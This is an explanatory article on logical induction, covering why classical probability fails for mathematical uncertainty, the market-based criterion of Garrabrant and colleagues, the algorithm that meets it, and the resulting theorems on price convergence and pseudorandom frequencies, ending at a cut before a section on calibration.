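# Logical induction: assigning probabilities to mathematical claims no trader can exploit

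## Why does ordinary probability theory fail for mathematics, and what was tried before 2016?

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it cannot yet prove or refute. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment. They treat probabilities as market prices and require that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profit from them at limited risk. The theory addresses ignorance about mathematics, which ordinary probability theory cannot handle even though it handles ignorance about the world well.

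Suppose someone knows exactly which program a computer runs, but not what it will output. If the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, their uncertainty is empirical, and they have to look at the coin to resolve it because thinking won't help. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and they have not worked it out, their uncertainty is logical, meaning that they are unsure what follows from facts they already have. They can resolve this kind of uncertainty by thinking alone.

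People are often uncertain about mathematical facts that are already determined. As Yuan (2016) remarks in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, most people asked for the 10^100th digit of pi would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10. The digit isn't random, but nobody can compute it. Similarly, before anyone tries any divisors, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. New proofs also change such beliefs. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Garrabrant and colleagues recall that it tempted them to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. The primes were the same as before, but people had worked out more about them. A theory of logical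 uncertainty ought to explain how much a result like Zhang's should change people's beliefs.

### Why a coherent reasoner has to know everything

An assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it gives 1 to every theorem and 0 to every contradiction, and if P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) for all sentences A and B. These are the usual laws of probability applied to logic.

Suppose A implies B. By the addition rule, P(B) is at least P(A and B), and "A and B" is equivalent to A because A implies B. So P(B) ≥ P(A). For example, Anna is at least as likely to own a pet as to own a dog. Now let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If B is true, it is a theorem, because the computation of the digit can be written out as a proof. A theorem follows from anything, so A implies B, and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false,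 the same reasoning applied to its negation gives P(B) = 0, so in neither case can the reasoner assign B a probability of 1/10.

This condition, knowing every logical consequence of what one knows, is called logical omniscience. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the dominant theories of rational choice assume it too, since they suppose that an agent facing a decision can carry out all the relevant computations. Bayes' theorem doesn't solve the problem, because a coherent reasoner changes its mind only when it learns something to which it had given a probability below 1. Yuan gives the example of a reasoner who believes the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and then comes to accept that those axioms are consistent. The reasoner can learn this because PA does not prove its own consistency,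 but it could never learn a digit of pi, because the digits follow from the axioms and it would already be certain of them.

### The Dutch book argument and the early responses

A well-known argument for keeping coherence goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It treats a person's probability for a claim as the price at which they will buy or sell a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who puts 60% on rain and 60% on no rain will pay $1.20 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays out, and so loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and a person can avoid every Dutch book exactly when their probabilities are coherent.

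In mathematics, this protection would take more computation than a reasoner can do. Suppose a reasoner will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and the bookie has computed the digit. If it is a 7, the bookie buys a ticket and collects the dollar. If it is not, the bookie sells a ticket and keeps the 10 cents. As Garrabrant and colleagues recount, the philosopher Ellery Eells concluded in 1990 that the bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. Bets form a Dutch book only if they lose under every possible result, which excludes bets on a horse race that win only because the bookie has already seen the result. A digit of pi has only one possible result, so a bookie who knows it always has a guaranteed win, even though losing to someone with inside information is arguably no sign of irrationality.

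According to the history given by Garrabrant and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good had recognised by 1950 that coherence requires logical omniscience, and he proposed a weaker condition for limited reasoners. In 1964 Haim Gaifman studied the ideal reasoner instead. He showed that every coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways of settling every sentence as true or false. This describes well a reasoner who has had unlimited time to think and doubts only the sentences that the axioms leave undecided. In 1967 Ian Hacking returned to limited reasoners and looked for approximate versions of coherence and of the Dutch book condition, with the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) relaxed until the reasoner has proved that A implies B.

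Hacking's approach permits ignorance but gives little guidance on what to believe while ignorant. Until there is a proof, it treats 10% and 99.9% as equally acceptable probabilities for the digit of pi, though most people would call 99.9% a mistake. In January 2015, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote that there was still no satisfactory theory of such reasoning, in a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015).

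### What a computer can reach in the limit

Part of the difficulty is a limit on what computers can do. Asked whether a given program ever stops, a procedure can answer "no" at first, run the program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right for every program, but there is no general way to tell whether a "no" is final. More generally, a function is computable in the limit if some procedure produces, for each input, an endless series of guesses that converges to the right value. There may be no way to know how close any particular guess is.

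Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable function is coherent with respect to PA. Roughly, if a program could compute such a function, it could also go through all the sentences in order, adding each sentence or its negation to a list so that the probability of the whole list stays above zero. At least one of the two choices always works. The finished list would be a complete and consistent extension of PA that a computer can generate, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. They also construct coherent functions that are computable in the limit, but take little comfort from them, because for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians also rely on long-run guarantees, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates improve.

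The problem gets worse if the reasoner should also learn general laws from examples. In 1964 Gaifman proposed what is called Gaifman's condition, that the probability of "every number has property F" should equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all the numbers up to n have it. If a computation can check F for each number, every true instance is a theorem, so a coherent reasoner who meets the condition is certain that every number has F whenever that is true. But Mercier and colleagues show that a coherent assignment meeting the condition in full must give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define the set of arithmetical truths, so no computer can reach such an assignment even in the limit.

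Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that the condition causes problems even if it is kept only for the simplest universal claims, those of the form "for every x, this check succeeds". Their technical report grew out of a MIRI workshop in July 2013. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), a computable process that converges to certainty about all true claims of this form, and has some plausible coherence properties, must eventually give arbitrarily low probabilities to some true claims of the form "for every x there is a y".

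Suppose the probabilities converge to a fully coherent limit. If the claim that a program stops on every input is false, the program runs forever on some input. The statement that it never stops on that input is a true universal claim of the simple form, so the process becomes certain of it, and by coherence the probability of the original claim falls to 0. If every true claim that a program always stops kept a probability of at least 1%, one could watch the probabilities settle and so sort the programs that always stop from those that do not. By a result in computability theory, no procedure can do this, even one that may revise its answer any finite number of times. The same argument rules out any other positive minimum.

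Garrabrant and colleagues read the result as a conflict between desirable properties. No computable process can at once be non-dogmatic (never settling on 0 or 1 without proof or disproof), coherent in even a weak sense in the limit, and certain of every universal claim whose instances all hold. They give up the third property. By Gödel's theorem, some true universal claims cannot be proved from the axioms, so some lasting doubt about those claims seems reasonable.

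### The Benford test and inductive coherence

Coherence in the limit is therefore achievable, but it is of little use by itself. A process can give a claim about a computation any probability until it has run the computation, then switch to 0 or 1, and still be coherent in the limit. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues observe in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) that this defeats the purpose, which was to have sensible probabilities before running the computation. MIRI's researchers made two attempts to define "sensible" in this context.

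*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a test based on frequencies. It uses the numbers 3↑ⁿ3, where each additional arrow means repeating the previous operation. One arrow gives 3³ = 27, two give 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion, and three give a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, whose first digit nobody is ever likely to know. All these numbers are powers of 3, and the first digits of the powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, which says that the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). So the reasonable probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" is log₁₀ 2, about 0.301. An algorithm passes the Benford test if, within a set time limit, its probabilities for these sentences converge to that number.

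Anyone can pass the test by writing 0.301 into the program, so the goal is to pass a general version that covers every "irreducible pattern". An irreducible pattern with probability p is a sequence of sentences, each provable or disprovable, whose truth values no fast program can tell from flips of a coin that lands "true" with probability p. More precisely, if a fast program k bits long selects sentences from the sequence, the fraction of true ones among the first m it selects must stay within c·k·√(log log m)/√m of p, for some constant c. This bound comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the running average of real coin flips strays from p.

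The algorithm that passes compares reference classes. To assign a probability to sentence number N, it tries the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each pair of short programs X and Y that both accept N, it collects the earlier sentences that both programs accept and that a time-limited search has settled. It then computes the fraction F of these Q sentences that are true. For each pair, the score of a candidate probability P is the larger of the length of X and |F − P|·√Q / (length of Y × √(log log Q)). For each P, the algorithm finds the lowest score that any X gives for each Y, then takes the highest of these scores. It outputs the P for which this result is lowest.

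This succeeds because only values of P near p keep the score bounded. Let Z be the program that picks out the pattern itself. If P is close to p, choosing X = Z keeps the score below a fixed bound for every Y, because no selection from an irreducible pattern deviates from p by more than chance allows. If P is wrong by some fixed amount, choosing Y = Z drives the score past any bound as evidence accumulates, because a short X leaves a persistent gap between F and P, and a long X raises the score by its length alone.

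It is plausible, but still only an assumption, that the leading digits of 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern. The larger gap is that Garrabrant and colleagues could not say whether the algorithm's probabilities converge for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. They also left open whether any machine could both pass the general test and converge to coherent beliefs.

*Inductive Coherence* starts from the opposite end, with the logical relations between sentences. Write Mₙ(φ) for the probability that a process gives to φ at its nth step, and say that a program lists sentences quickly if it reaches the nth one in a time polynomial in n. The process is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

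1. Its probability for a plain contradiction tends to 0.
2. If a program quickly lists sentences φ₁, φ₂, … each of which provably implies the next, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
3. If a program quickly lists triples φₙ, ψₙ, χₙ of which provably exactly one is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1.

Most of the consequences come from condition 3. Using a contradiction for two of its three sentences shows that the probabilities of any quickly listed series of theorems tend to 1, even if the lengths of their shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially. Similarly, if f(n) is a computation that returns 0, returns 1 or runs forever, the probabilities of "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" must eventually add up to at most 1, long before anyone can run f(n). Coherence in the limit also follows, because a program may list the same sentence repeatedly.

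Garrabrant and colleagues meet the conditions by adapting an algorithm that Demski published in 2012. At step n, the algorithm draws 2ⁿ random programs, reads their outputs as claims, and discards any program whose claims it can show to conflict with claims it has already accepted. The probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up among the accepted claims. A short program that lists only theorems is almost sure to be among so many draws, and in the long run the algorithm discards any program that contradicts it.

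This does not tie the probabilities to frequencies. The ten probabilities for a late digit of pi must add up to nearly 1, but they could do so with 91% on one digit and 1% on each of the others, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that they have no reason to expect 10% on each. Outside reviewers were more critical. One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) saw no clear reason why these conditions were the right ones, put the running time at double-exponential, and suspected that no procedure could decide how close a given Mₙ(φ) is to its limit. That suspicion was correct, because such a procedure would make the limit computable to any accuracy, and no coherent assignment over arithmetic is computable. The complaint therefore applies to every method with a coherent limit, including logical induction.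 The doubt about the choice of conditions was specific to Garrabrant and colleagues' paper and harder to answer.

By the spring of 2016 MIRI had an algorithm for each property but, in the words of its *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, "found that it is difficult to get both at once". One algorithm used counts of similar sentences and the other used implications between sentences, and neither suggested a way to combine them. Adding more conditions by hand was also unattractive. *Logical Induction* lists seventeen desiderata from the literature, some of which contradict each other, and the list doesn't show which are compatible or what is missing. Classical probability theory offered a better model, since all its laws follow from the single requirement that no bookie can guarantee a profit. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the form of that requirement but limited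 the bookies to strategies that a computer can produce in polynomial time.

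## What does the market criterion demand, and how can a computer meet it?

Limiting the bookies in this way requires a definition of what the bets are on, what counts as known on a given day, and how to value a bet on a sentence that may never be proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues divide time into days and build the definition from five parts: a deductive process, a market, traders, plausible worlds and exploitation.

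### The definition

A deductive process is a computable procedure that releases a growing finite list of proved sentences, where Dₙ is the list on day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The process is like mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a shared database.

A market is a computable sequence of daily price lists P₁, P₂, …. Each list gives every sentence a price, a rational number from 0 to 1, which represents the reasoner's probability for that sentence. Like a ticket in the Dutch book argument, a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and traders may buy or sell any number of shares at the day's price. The reasoner must write down a probability today but may improve it tomorrow, so the division into days separates what it already believes from what it could still work out.

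A trader is a rule that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy lists finitely many sentences and gives, for each, a formula for the number of shares to buy. A negative number means selling. A trader may sell shares it does not own; it then receives the price now and owes $1 per share if the sentence is true. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader might buy four shares of the first and sell three of the second and one of the third, for a net payment of 360 − 15 − 98 = 247 cents. By ordinary arithmetic, the holding is worth $3 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so the trader gains either way.

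The formulas may use any prices up to and including the current day's. They may combine these by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and computing 1/max(1, x), a form of division that never divides by zero. With these operations a trader can profit from a sentence φ without knowing what φ means. For example, it can compare φ with "not not φ", buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, where the number of shares of each equals the price difference in dollars. At prices of 40 and 55 cents, it buys 0.15 shares for 6 cents and sells 0.15 shares for 8.25 cents. The two holdings cancel whether φ is true or false, so the trader keeps 2.25 cents.

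A trader is efficiently computable if a computer can write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n. The bound applies only to writing the strategy's formulas, and computing the prices that go into them may take far longer.

The definition uses plausible worlds to value a trader's holdings on day n. A plausible world assigns true or false to every sentence, respects "and", "or" and "not", and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. It can be mathematically impossible. For example, until the deductive process has released the relevant proofs, some plausible worlds make the same digit of pi both a 7 and an 8. This loose standard is useful because a computer can check with a truth table whether a pattern of truth values for finitely many sentences fits the finite list Dₙ, whereas no program can decide in general whether such a pattern is consistent with Peano arithmetic.

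In a given world, a trader's net worth is its cash, which may be negative, plus $1 for each share it holds in a true sentence and minus $1 for each such share it owes. After day n this is W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), where Tᵢ is the trade on day i and W is the world. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over every day n and every world plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and it is then called a logical inductor over the deductive process.

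The criterion is weaker than the classical ban on Dutch books in that it lets a trader win any finite amount. A logical inductor can misprice a sentence for a million days as long as the mistakes don't add up to unlimited gains. The criterion is also stricter, because a trader can exploit the market without a certain profit. For example, a trader that spends at most $1 in total and keeps collecting shares of a sentence without limit exploits the market if, on every day, the sentence is true in some plausible world, even if no proof of it is ever found.

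The lower bound matters too. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares and sells them at a higher price, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. It profits from each round, but the amount it could lose while holding the shares grows without limit from round to round, so it does not exploit the market.

### Two trades and how to value them

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share each day, and the proof appears on day 10. On day 9 the sentence is still false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost $4.50. From day 10 the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the ten shares that cost $5 are worth $10. The trader exploits the market because its net worth rises by 50 cents a day forever after that and never falls below −$4.50.

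The other example from Garrabrant and colleagues involves two sentences φ and ψ that Peano arithmetic can't prove, although it can prove "φ or ψ". A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. At first it could lose the whole $5, because both sentences are false in some plausible worlds. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, at least one of the sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 in total. The trader is then at least $5 ahead, even though neither φ nor ψ will ever be proved. If it can keep buying at those prices, it exploits the market.

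A simpler market would pay out on a sentence only when a proof of it appears. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, such a market would predict whether sentences are provable. If the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, shares in φ and in "not φ" would both be worthless, and the sum of their prices would tend towards 0. Plausible worlds let undecidable sentences keep prices above 0, while the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to 1. According to *Market Logic I*, an approximation of classical probability emerges only because the theory assumes classical logic by allowing bets on every combination of sentences with "and", "or" and "not".

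### Why traders must be efficient and their trades continuous

If traders had unlimited running time, no computable market could meet the criterion. The market is a program, so a trader with enough time could compute the day's prices in advance. It could then bet for or against a sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents, and win at least 50 cents on every bet. An efficient trader can't compute the prices in time if the market takes much longer to run than the trader is allowed.

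The exact limit on traders' running time is a matter of choice. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition". It is convenient because a polynomial-time procedure that calls another one still runs in polynomial time. With only linear-time traders, the same method would produce a market that is faster to compute but whose prices reflect fewer patterns.

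Continuity prevents the same trick from being done another way. A trader's formulas respond to the day's prices without the trader having to compute those prices. If a formula could jump, a very simple trader could buy one share when the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. This strategy would win at every possible price for the sentence just described. The trader would also trade at every price, but the algorithm depends on finding prices at which the trader does nothing.

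If the number of shares varies continuously with the price, and the trader buys at one price and sells at another, then at some price in between it does neither. This restriction limits the trader only slightly. It can still buy one share at 49 cents or less and sell one at 51 cents or more, as long as it shifts gradually between the two. In effect, the trader responds to prices with finite but arbitrarily fine precision.

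### Finding prices that defeat one trader

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by giving an algorithm with three parts. The first part, MarketMaker, takes the past prices and a single trader's strategy for day n. It returns prices at which that strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, plausible or not.

Let p be a possible price for a sentence and T(p) the number of shares that the trader would buy at that price. MarketMaker relies on the map

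p → max(0, min(1, p + T(p))),

which adds the trade to the price and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but it moves the price in the right direction, up if the trader buys and down if it sells. With several sentences, the map adjusts all their prices at once, and each trade may depend on every price. Brouwer's fixed point theorem says that a continuous map from a cube of any dimension to itself leaves at least one point where it is. Here the points of the cube are the possible price lists for the sentences in the strategy, and the map is continuous because the trades are.

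At a fixed point, if the trader buys a sentence, its price must already be 1, since otherwise the map would raise it. If the trader sells, the price must already be 0. Buying at $1 can't make a profit because the sentence is worth at most $1, and selling at $0 can't because it is worth at least $0. The trader makes no trade on any other sentence, so it gains nothing in any world.

For instance, a trader that buys 0.5 − p shares buys when the price p is below 50 cents and sells when it is above. The map sends every p to p + 0.5 − p = 0.5, so the price is 0.5 and the trader makes no trade. If the trader buys one share at any price, the map sends every p to 1, and the trader pays $1 for a share that can never be worth more.

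Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point without giving a way to compute it, and the fixed point may not be a rational number. For example, a trader that buys 0.5 − p² shares at price p has its fixed point at 1/√2. MarketMaker therefore approximates the fixed point. It goes through the finite lists of rational prices and, for each one, computes the trader's gain under every assignment of true and false to the sentences in the strategy. It stops at the first list where no gain exceeds 2⁻ⁿ. Such a list must exist, because gains vary continuously with prices and are at most zero at the fixed point. Over all days, the trader wins at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so it cannot exploit the market.

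### Combining all the traders

MarketMaker sets prices that keep one trader from exploiting the market, but a logical inductor has to withstand every efficient trader. Their orders can be combined into those of a single trader, but not by simply adding them up. If one trader wins $1 a day and another loses $1 a day, the sum breaks even, so the market never has to correct the mistake that the winner found.

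The second part of the algorithm, Budgeter, solves this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars. If some plausible world has already put the trader's loss at b or more on an earlier day, Budgeter cancels all its further orders. Otherwise it multiplies the day's order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

1 / max(1, loss on the new order / money left),

where the money left in a world is b plus the net worth of the earlier trades in that world. Take a trader with $1 and no earlier trades that orders five shares at 40 cents. It could lose $2, twice what it has, so Budgeter halves the order to two and a half shares. At 10 cents a share the order would cost only 50 cents and Budgeter would leave it unchanged. The cut is itself a continuous formula in the price, so the result is still a legitimate strategy.

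A new proof can let a trader buy more. Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 has bought a share of φ at 60 cents and now wants a share of ψ at 80 cents. While both sentences could still be false, the trader has only 40 cents in the worst case, so Budgeter halves the order. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, worlds where both are false are no longer plausible. If ψ is false, φ must be true, so the φ share pays $1 and the trader has $1.40 to cover the 80-cent loss. Budgeter therefore allows the whole order.

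Budgeter caps a trader's losses at b in every plausible world, and it doesn't change the trades of a trader whose losses would have stayed below b. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so it still exploits the market if its budget b is large enough.

The third part, TradingFirm, first needs a list of all efficient traders. No program can reliably tell which other programs run in polynomial time, so TradingFirm pairs every program with every polynomial and treats each pair as a trader. On day n, it runs the program for the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't output a valid strategy by then, that trader does nothing for the day. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and no others. Trader k joins on day k, so only finitely many are active at a time.

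TradingFirm then adds together every trader k at every whole-dollar budget b, with weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ:

order on day n = Σₖ Σ_b 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × (trader k's order, cut to budget b).

The sum over budgets has infinitely many terms, but it is easy to compute because each trader can have lost only a limited amount by day n. All budgets above that limit give the same order, so their weights combine into one term. The weights also keep the firm's losses small. Trader k with budget b can cost the firm at most b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ dollars. The numbers 2⁻ᵏ add up to 1 and the numbers b × 2⁻ᵇ add up to 2, so the total loss is at most $2.

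If any efficient trader exploits the market, TradingFirm therefore does too. Suppose trader 10 exploits the market with a budget of $5. Its weight is 2⁻¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768, so when it is $1 million ahead, it has contributed about $30 to the firm. The other traders' losses can reduce the firm's total by at most $2. As the trader's gains grow without limit, so do the firm's, and the trades the trader missed before joining make only a finite difference.

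The full algorithm repeats two steps on each day n. TradingFirm writes its combined order as a formula in the day's unknown prices, and MarketMaker then finds prices at which that order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The result is a logical inductor because no efficient trader can exploit the market. If one did, TradingFirm would win unlimited amounts, but MarketMaker keeps its total winnings below $1.

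The algorithm has an advantage because traders must commit to a formula first, and it inspects that formula before setting the price. This lets one program withstand every trader in an infinite list without understanding any of their strategies.

### Running time and the comparison with Solomonoff induction

Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for the running time. They call it "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the rational numbers. Elsewhere they call it "abysmal". The algorithm is slow because MarketMaker searches for prices by brute force, and for each price list it tries, it may have to check 2ᵐ truth assignments, where m is the number of sentences in the day's order. The term "efficient" applies to the traders, not to the market. A faster logical inductor may have prices that settle more slowly, but the paper leaves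 the exact trade-off open.

Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's method predicts the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s by combining the predictions of every computable hypothesis about the sequence. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight, and Bayes' theorem shifts weight towards those that predict well. No computer can run the full method, but machine learning widely uses its basic approach of combining many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will be useful in the same indirect way.

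The algorithm works in much the same way. Traders late in the list start with tiny weights, and a trader that has made money can place larger orders before Budgeter cuts them. The main difference is that a trader needs to detect only one kind of mistake, while each of Solomonoff's experts predicts the whole sequence. If the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to much less than $1, a trader can buy both and profit whichever is true. The market thus combines many pieces of knowledge, none of which is a prediction by itself.

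Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, but it becomes computable if one limits the running time of its hypotheses, just as logical induction limits the running time of its traders. The difference in computability between the two methods therefore matters less than it seems.

In the limit, logical induction can also assign probabilities to streams of data, as Solomonoff's method does. Each bit of data, perhaps from a webcam, is represented by one of an endless supply of new symbols b₁, b₂, … that the axioms leave unconstrained. Garrabrant and colleagues report that the limit beliefs P∞, the probabilities to which the prices converge, give every finite string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the weight that Solomonoff's method gives it. Unlike Solomonoff's method, P∞ also gives positive probability to the bit sequences that encode complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic. But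 P∞, like Solomonoff's method, is uncomputable.

### Is every logical inductor a market of traders?

The criterion specifies only which prices are acceptable, so some other algorithm might produce acceptable prices without simulating any traders. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a market of traders could have produced those prices too.

Any prices that meet the criterion also clear a market. In this market, all the efficient traders trade at those prices, with budgets that add up to a finite total, and one more trader takes the opposite side of their combined order every day. Total demand is therefore zero, so the prices clear the market.

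So far the argument would work for any prices, including foolish ones. The budgets make it informative, because the extra trader loses whatever the others gain. In the market that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, it would have to keep selling shares at a loss of 50 cents each, and would use up any finite budget. If no efficient trader can exploit the prices, the others' combined gains have a limit, and the extra trader can keep trading forever on a finite budget.

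The result describes all logical inductors as those whose prices let all the efficient traders trade against one further trader that never goes broke. It shows that some market would match any logical inductor's prices, but not that every logical inductor works by running a market inside itself. It also doesn't help anyone find such prices, because the extra trader's orders are calculated from prices already known. The traders' orders alone may not even identify those prices, because if the extra trader opposes the others at every possible price, then every price clears the market.

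## What does a logical inductor come to believe about mathematics and about itself?

Garrabrant and colleagues derive dozens of theorems from the criterion, mostly by one method. They suppose that a market lacks some good property, describe an efficient trader that profits each time the flaw appears, and check that the trader can never lose more than a fixed amount. That trader would exploit the market, so every logical inductor must have the property.

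### Why prices settle

The simplest result is that the price of every sentence converges to a limit, which is its probability under the limit beliefs P∞. Suppose instead that a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could start buying when the price drops below 45 cents, own a full share by 40, start selling above 55, and own nothing by 60. Trading gradually keeps its orders continuous. It never holds more than one share, so it is never more than 45 cents behind, and each full swing earns it at least 10 cents. Endless swings would therefore bring it unlimited profit at limited risk, which a logical inductor doesn't allow. The same argument works for any gap between the low and high prices, so no price can keep swinging forever.

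Similar trades show that P∞ is coherent. For example, a theorem's price can't settle below $1, for the same reason that "1 + 1 = 2" can't stay at 50 cents. P∞ is also non-dogmatic. If the price of a sentence that the axioms leave undecided sank to 0, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share at 50 cents, one at 25 cents, one at 12.5 cents and so on, getting unlimited shares for $1 in total. On streams of bits, P∞ strictly dominates Solomonoff's prior (the universal semimeasure). It gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the prior does, but no fixed multiple of the prior is at least as large as P∞ on every string.

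### Patterns that run ahead of proof

A program that waits for proofs assigns probability 1 to every theorem in the limit. Giving good probabilities before a proof is found is harder. A market learns a sequence of probabilities in a timely manner if its error on the nth sentence, measured on day n, shrinks to zero as n grows.

The first result of this kind is provability induction. If an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this for all inputs at once. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, because a record of the run proves it. If the proof for input n appears only on day 2ⁿ, then on day 100 the proof of the hundredth sentence is still about 10³⁰ days away, but a computer can write down the sentence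 itself almost at once. Once the market has learned the pattern, it prices the nth sentence near $1 by day n.

The trader behind this result buys a share of φₙ on day n if it costs less than, say, 95 cents. It then waits for the proof, which makes the share worth $1, and looks for the next cheap sentence. It holds at most one unproved share at a time, so it never risks more than $1, and if cheap sentences kept turning up it would gain without limit. The trader may be too slow to keep up with the deductive process, so it spends a limited number of steps each day checking for the proof and treats the sentence as open until a check succeeds. Finding the proof late delays its next purchase but doesn't lose it any money.

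Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

The sentences φ₁, φ₄, φ₉, … also form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so the market eventually prices sentence number n² correctly on day n, as well as sentence number n. The same holds with any other polynomial in place of n².

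The market also learns how sentences are related, even when it can't tell which are true. In the example, its prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" on input n come to add up to $1 in a timely manner. If the sum stayed below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share of each and wait for one to pay $1. More generally, if exactly three of every seven sentences are true, the seven prices come to add up to about $3, even while new evidence moves the individual prices. The three conditions of inductive coherence follow as special cases.

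### Frequencies when nothing better is available

Like inductive coherence, these relations leave open what each price should be. The theorem on pseudorandom sequences fills this gap.

The theorem uses weightings to define what it means for a sequence of sentences to have no detectable pattern. A weighting gives each sentence a weight from 0 to 1, with an infinite total, so it selects infinitely many sentences, some perhaps only partly. The weights must come from efficiently computable formulas that vary continuously with the market's prices. A sequence of sentences, each provable or refutable, is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences tends to p under every such weighting. This means that no efficient method, even one that can see the prices, can pick out a part of the sequence that is true more or less often than the rest. For such a sequence, the theorem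 states that Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth sentence on day n, tends to p.

For example, let φₙ be the sentence "the A(n)th digit of pi is a 7", where A is the Ackermann function. A grows so fast that nobody could compute these digits except for the smallest n. If the digits are pseudorandom in this sense, the price of φₙ on day n tends to 10 cents as n grows. Much later, when the deductive process settles the sentence, its price moves to $0 or $1.

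Suppose instead that the price fell below 8 cents again and again. A trader could buy on those days, holding at most one unsettled share at a time. Its purchases are a weighting of the permitted kind, so by assumption about 10% of its shares pay out. It pays less than 8 cents for shares that return 10 cents on average, so its profit grows without limit. Provability induction is the special case p = 1, since a sequence of theorems is true with frequency 1 under any weighting.

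Nobody has proved that the digits of pi pass this test, so the 10% depends on an assumption. The assumption matters little, because if an efficient method could predict some of the digits, traders would use it and the prices would reflect it. The same theorem gives the Benford probability of about 0.301 that the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1, if these digits are pseudorandom to the market. A single criterion thus yields both the frequencies and the logical relations, which MIRI's earlier algorithms had achieved only separately.

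### Calibration and bias

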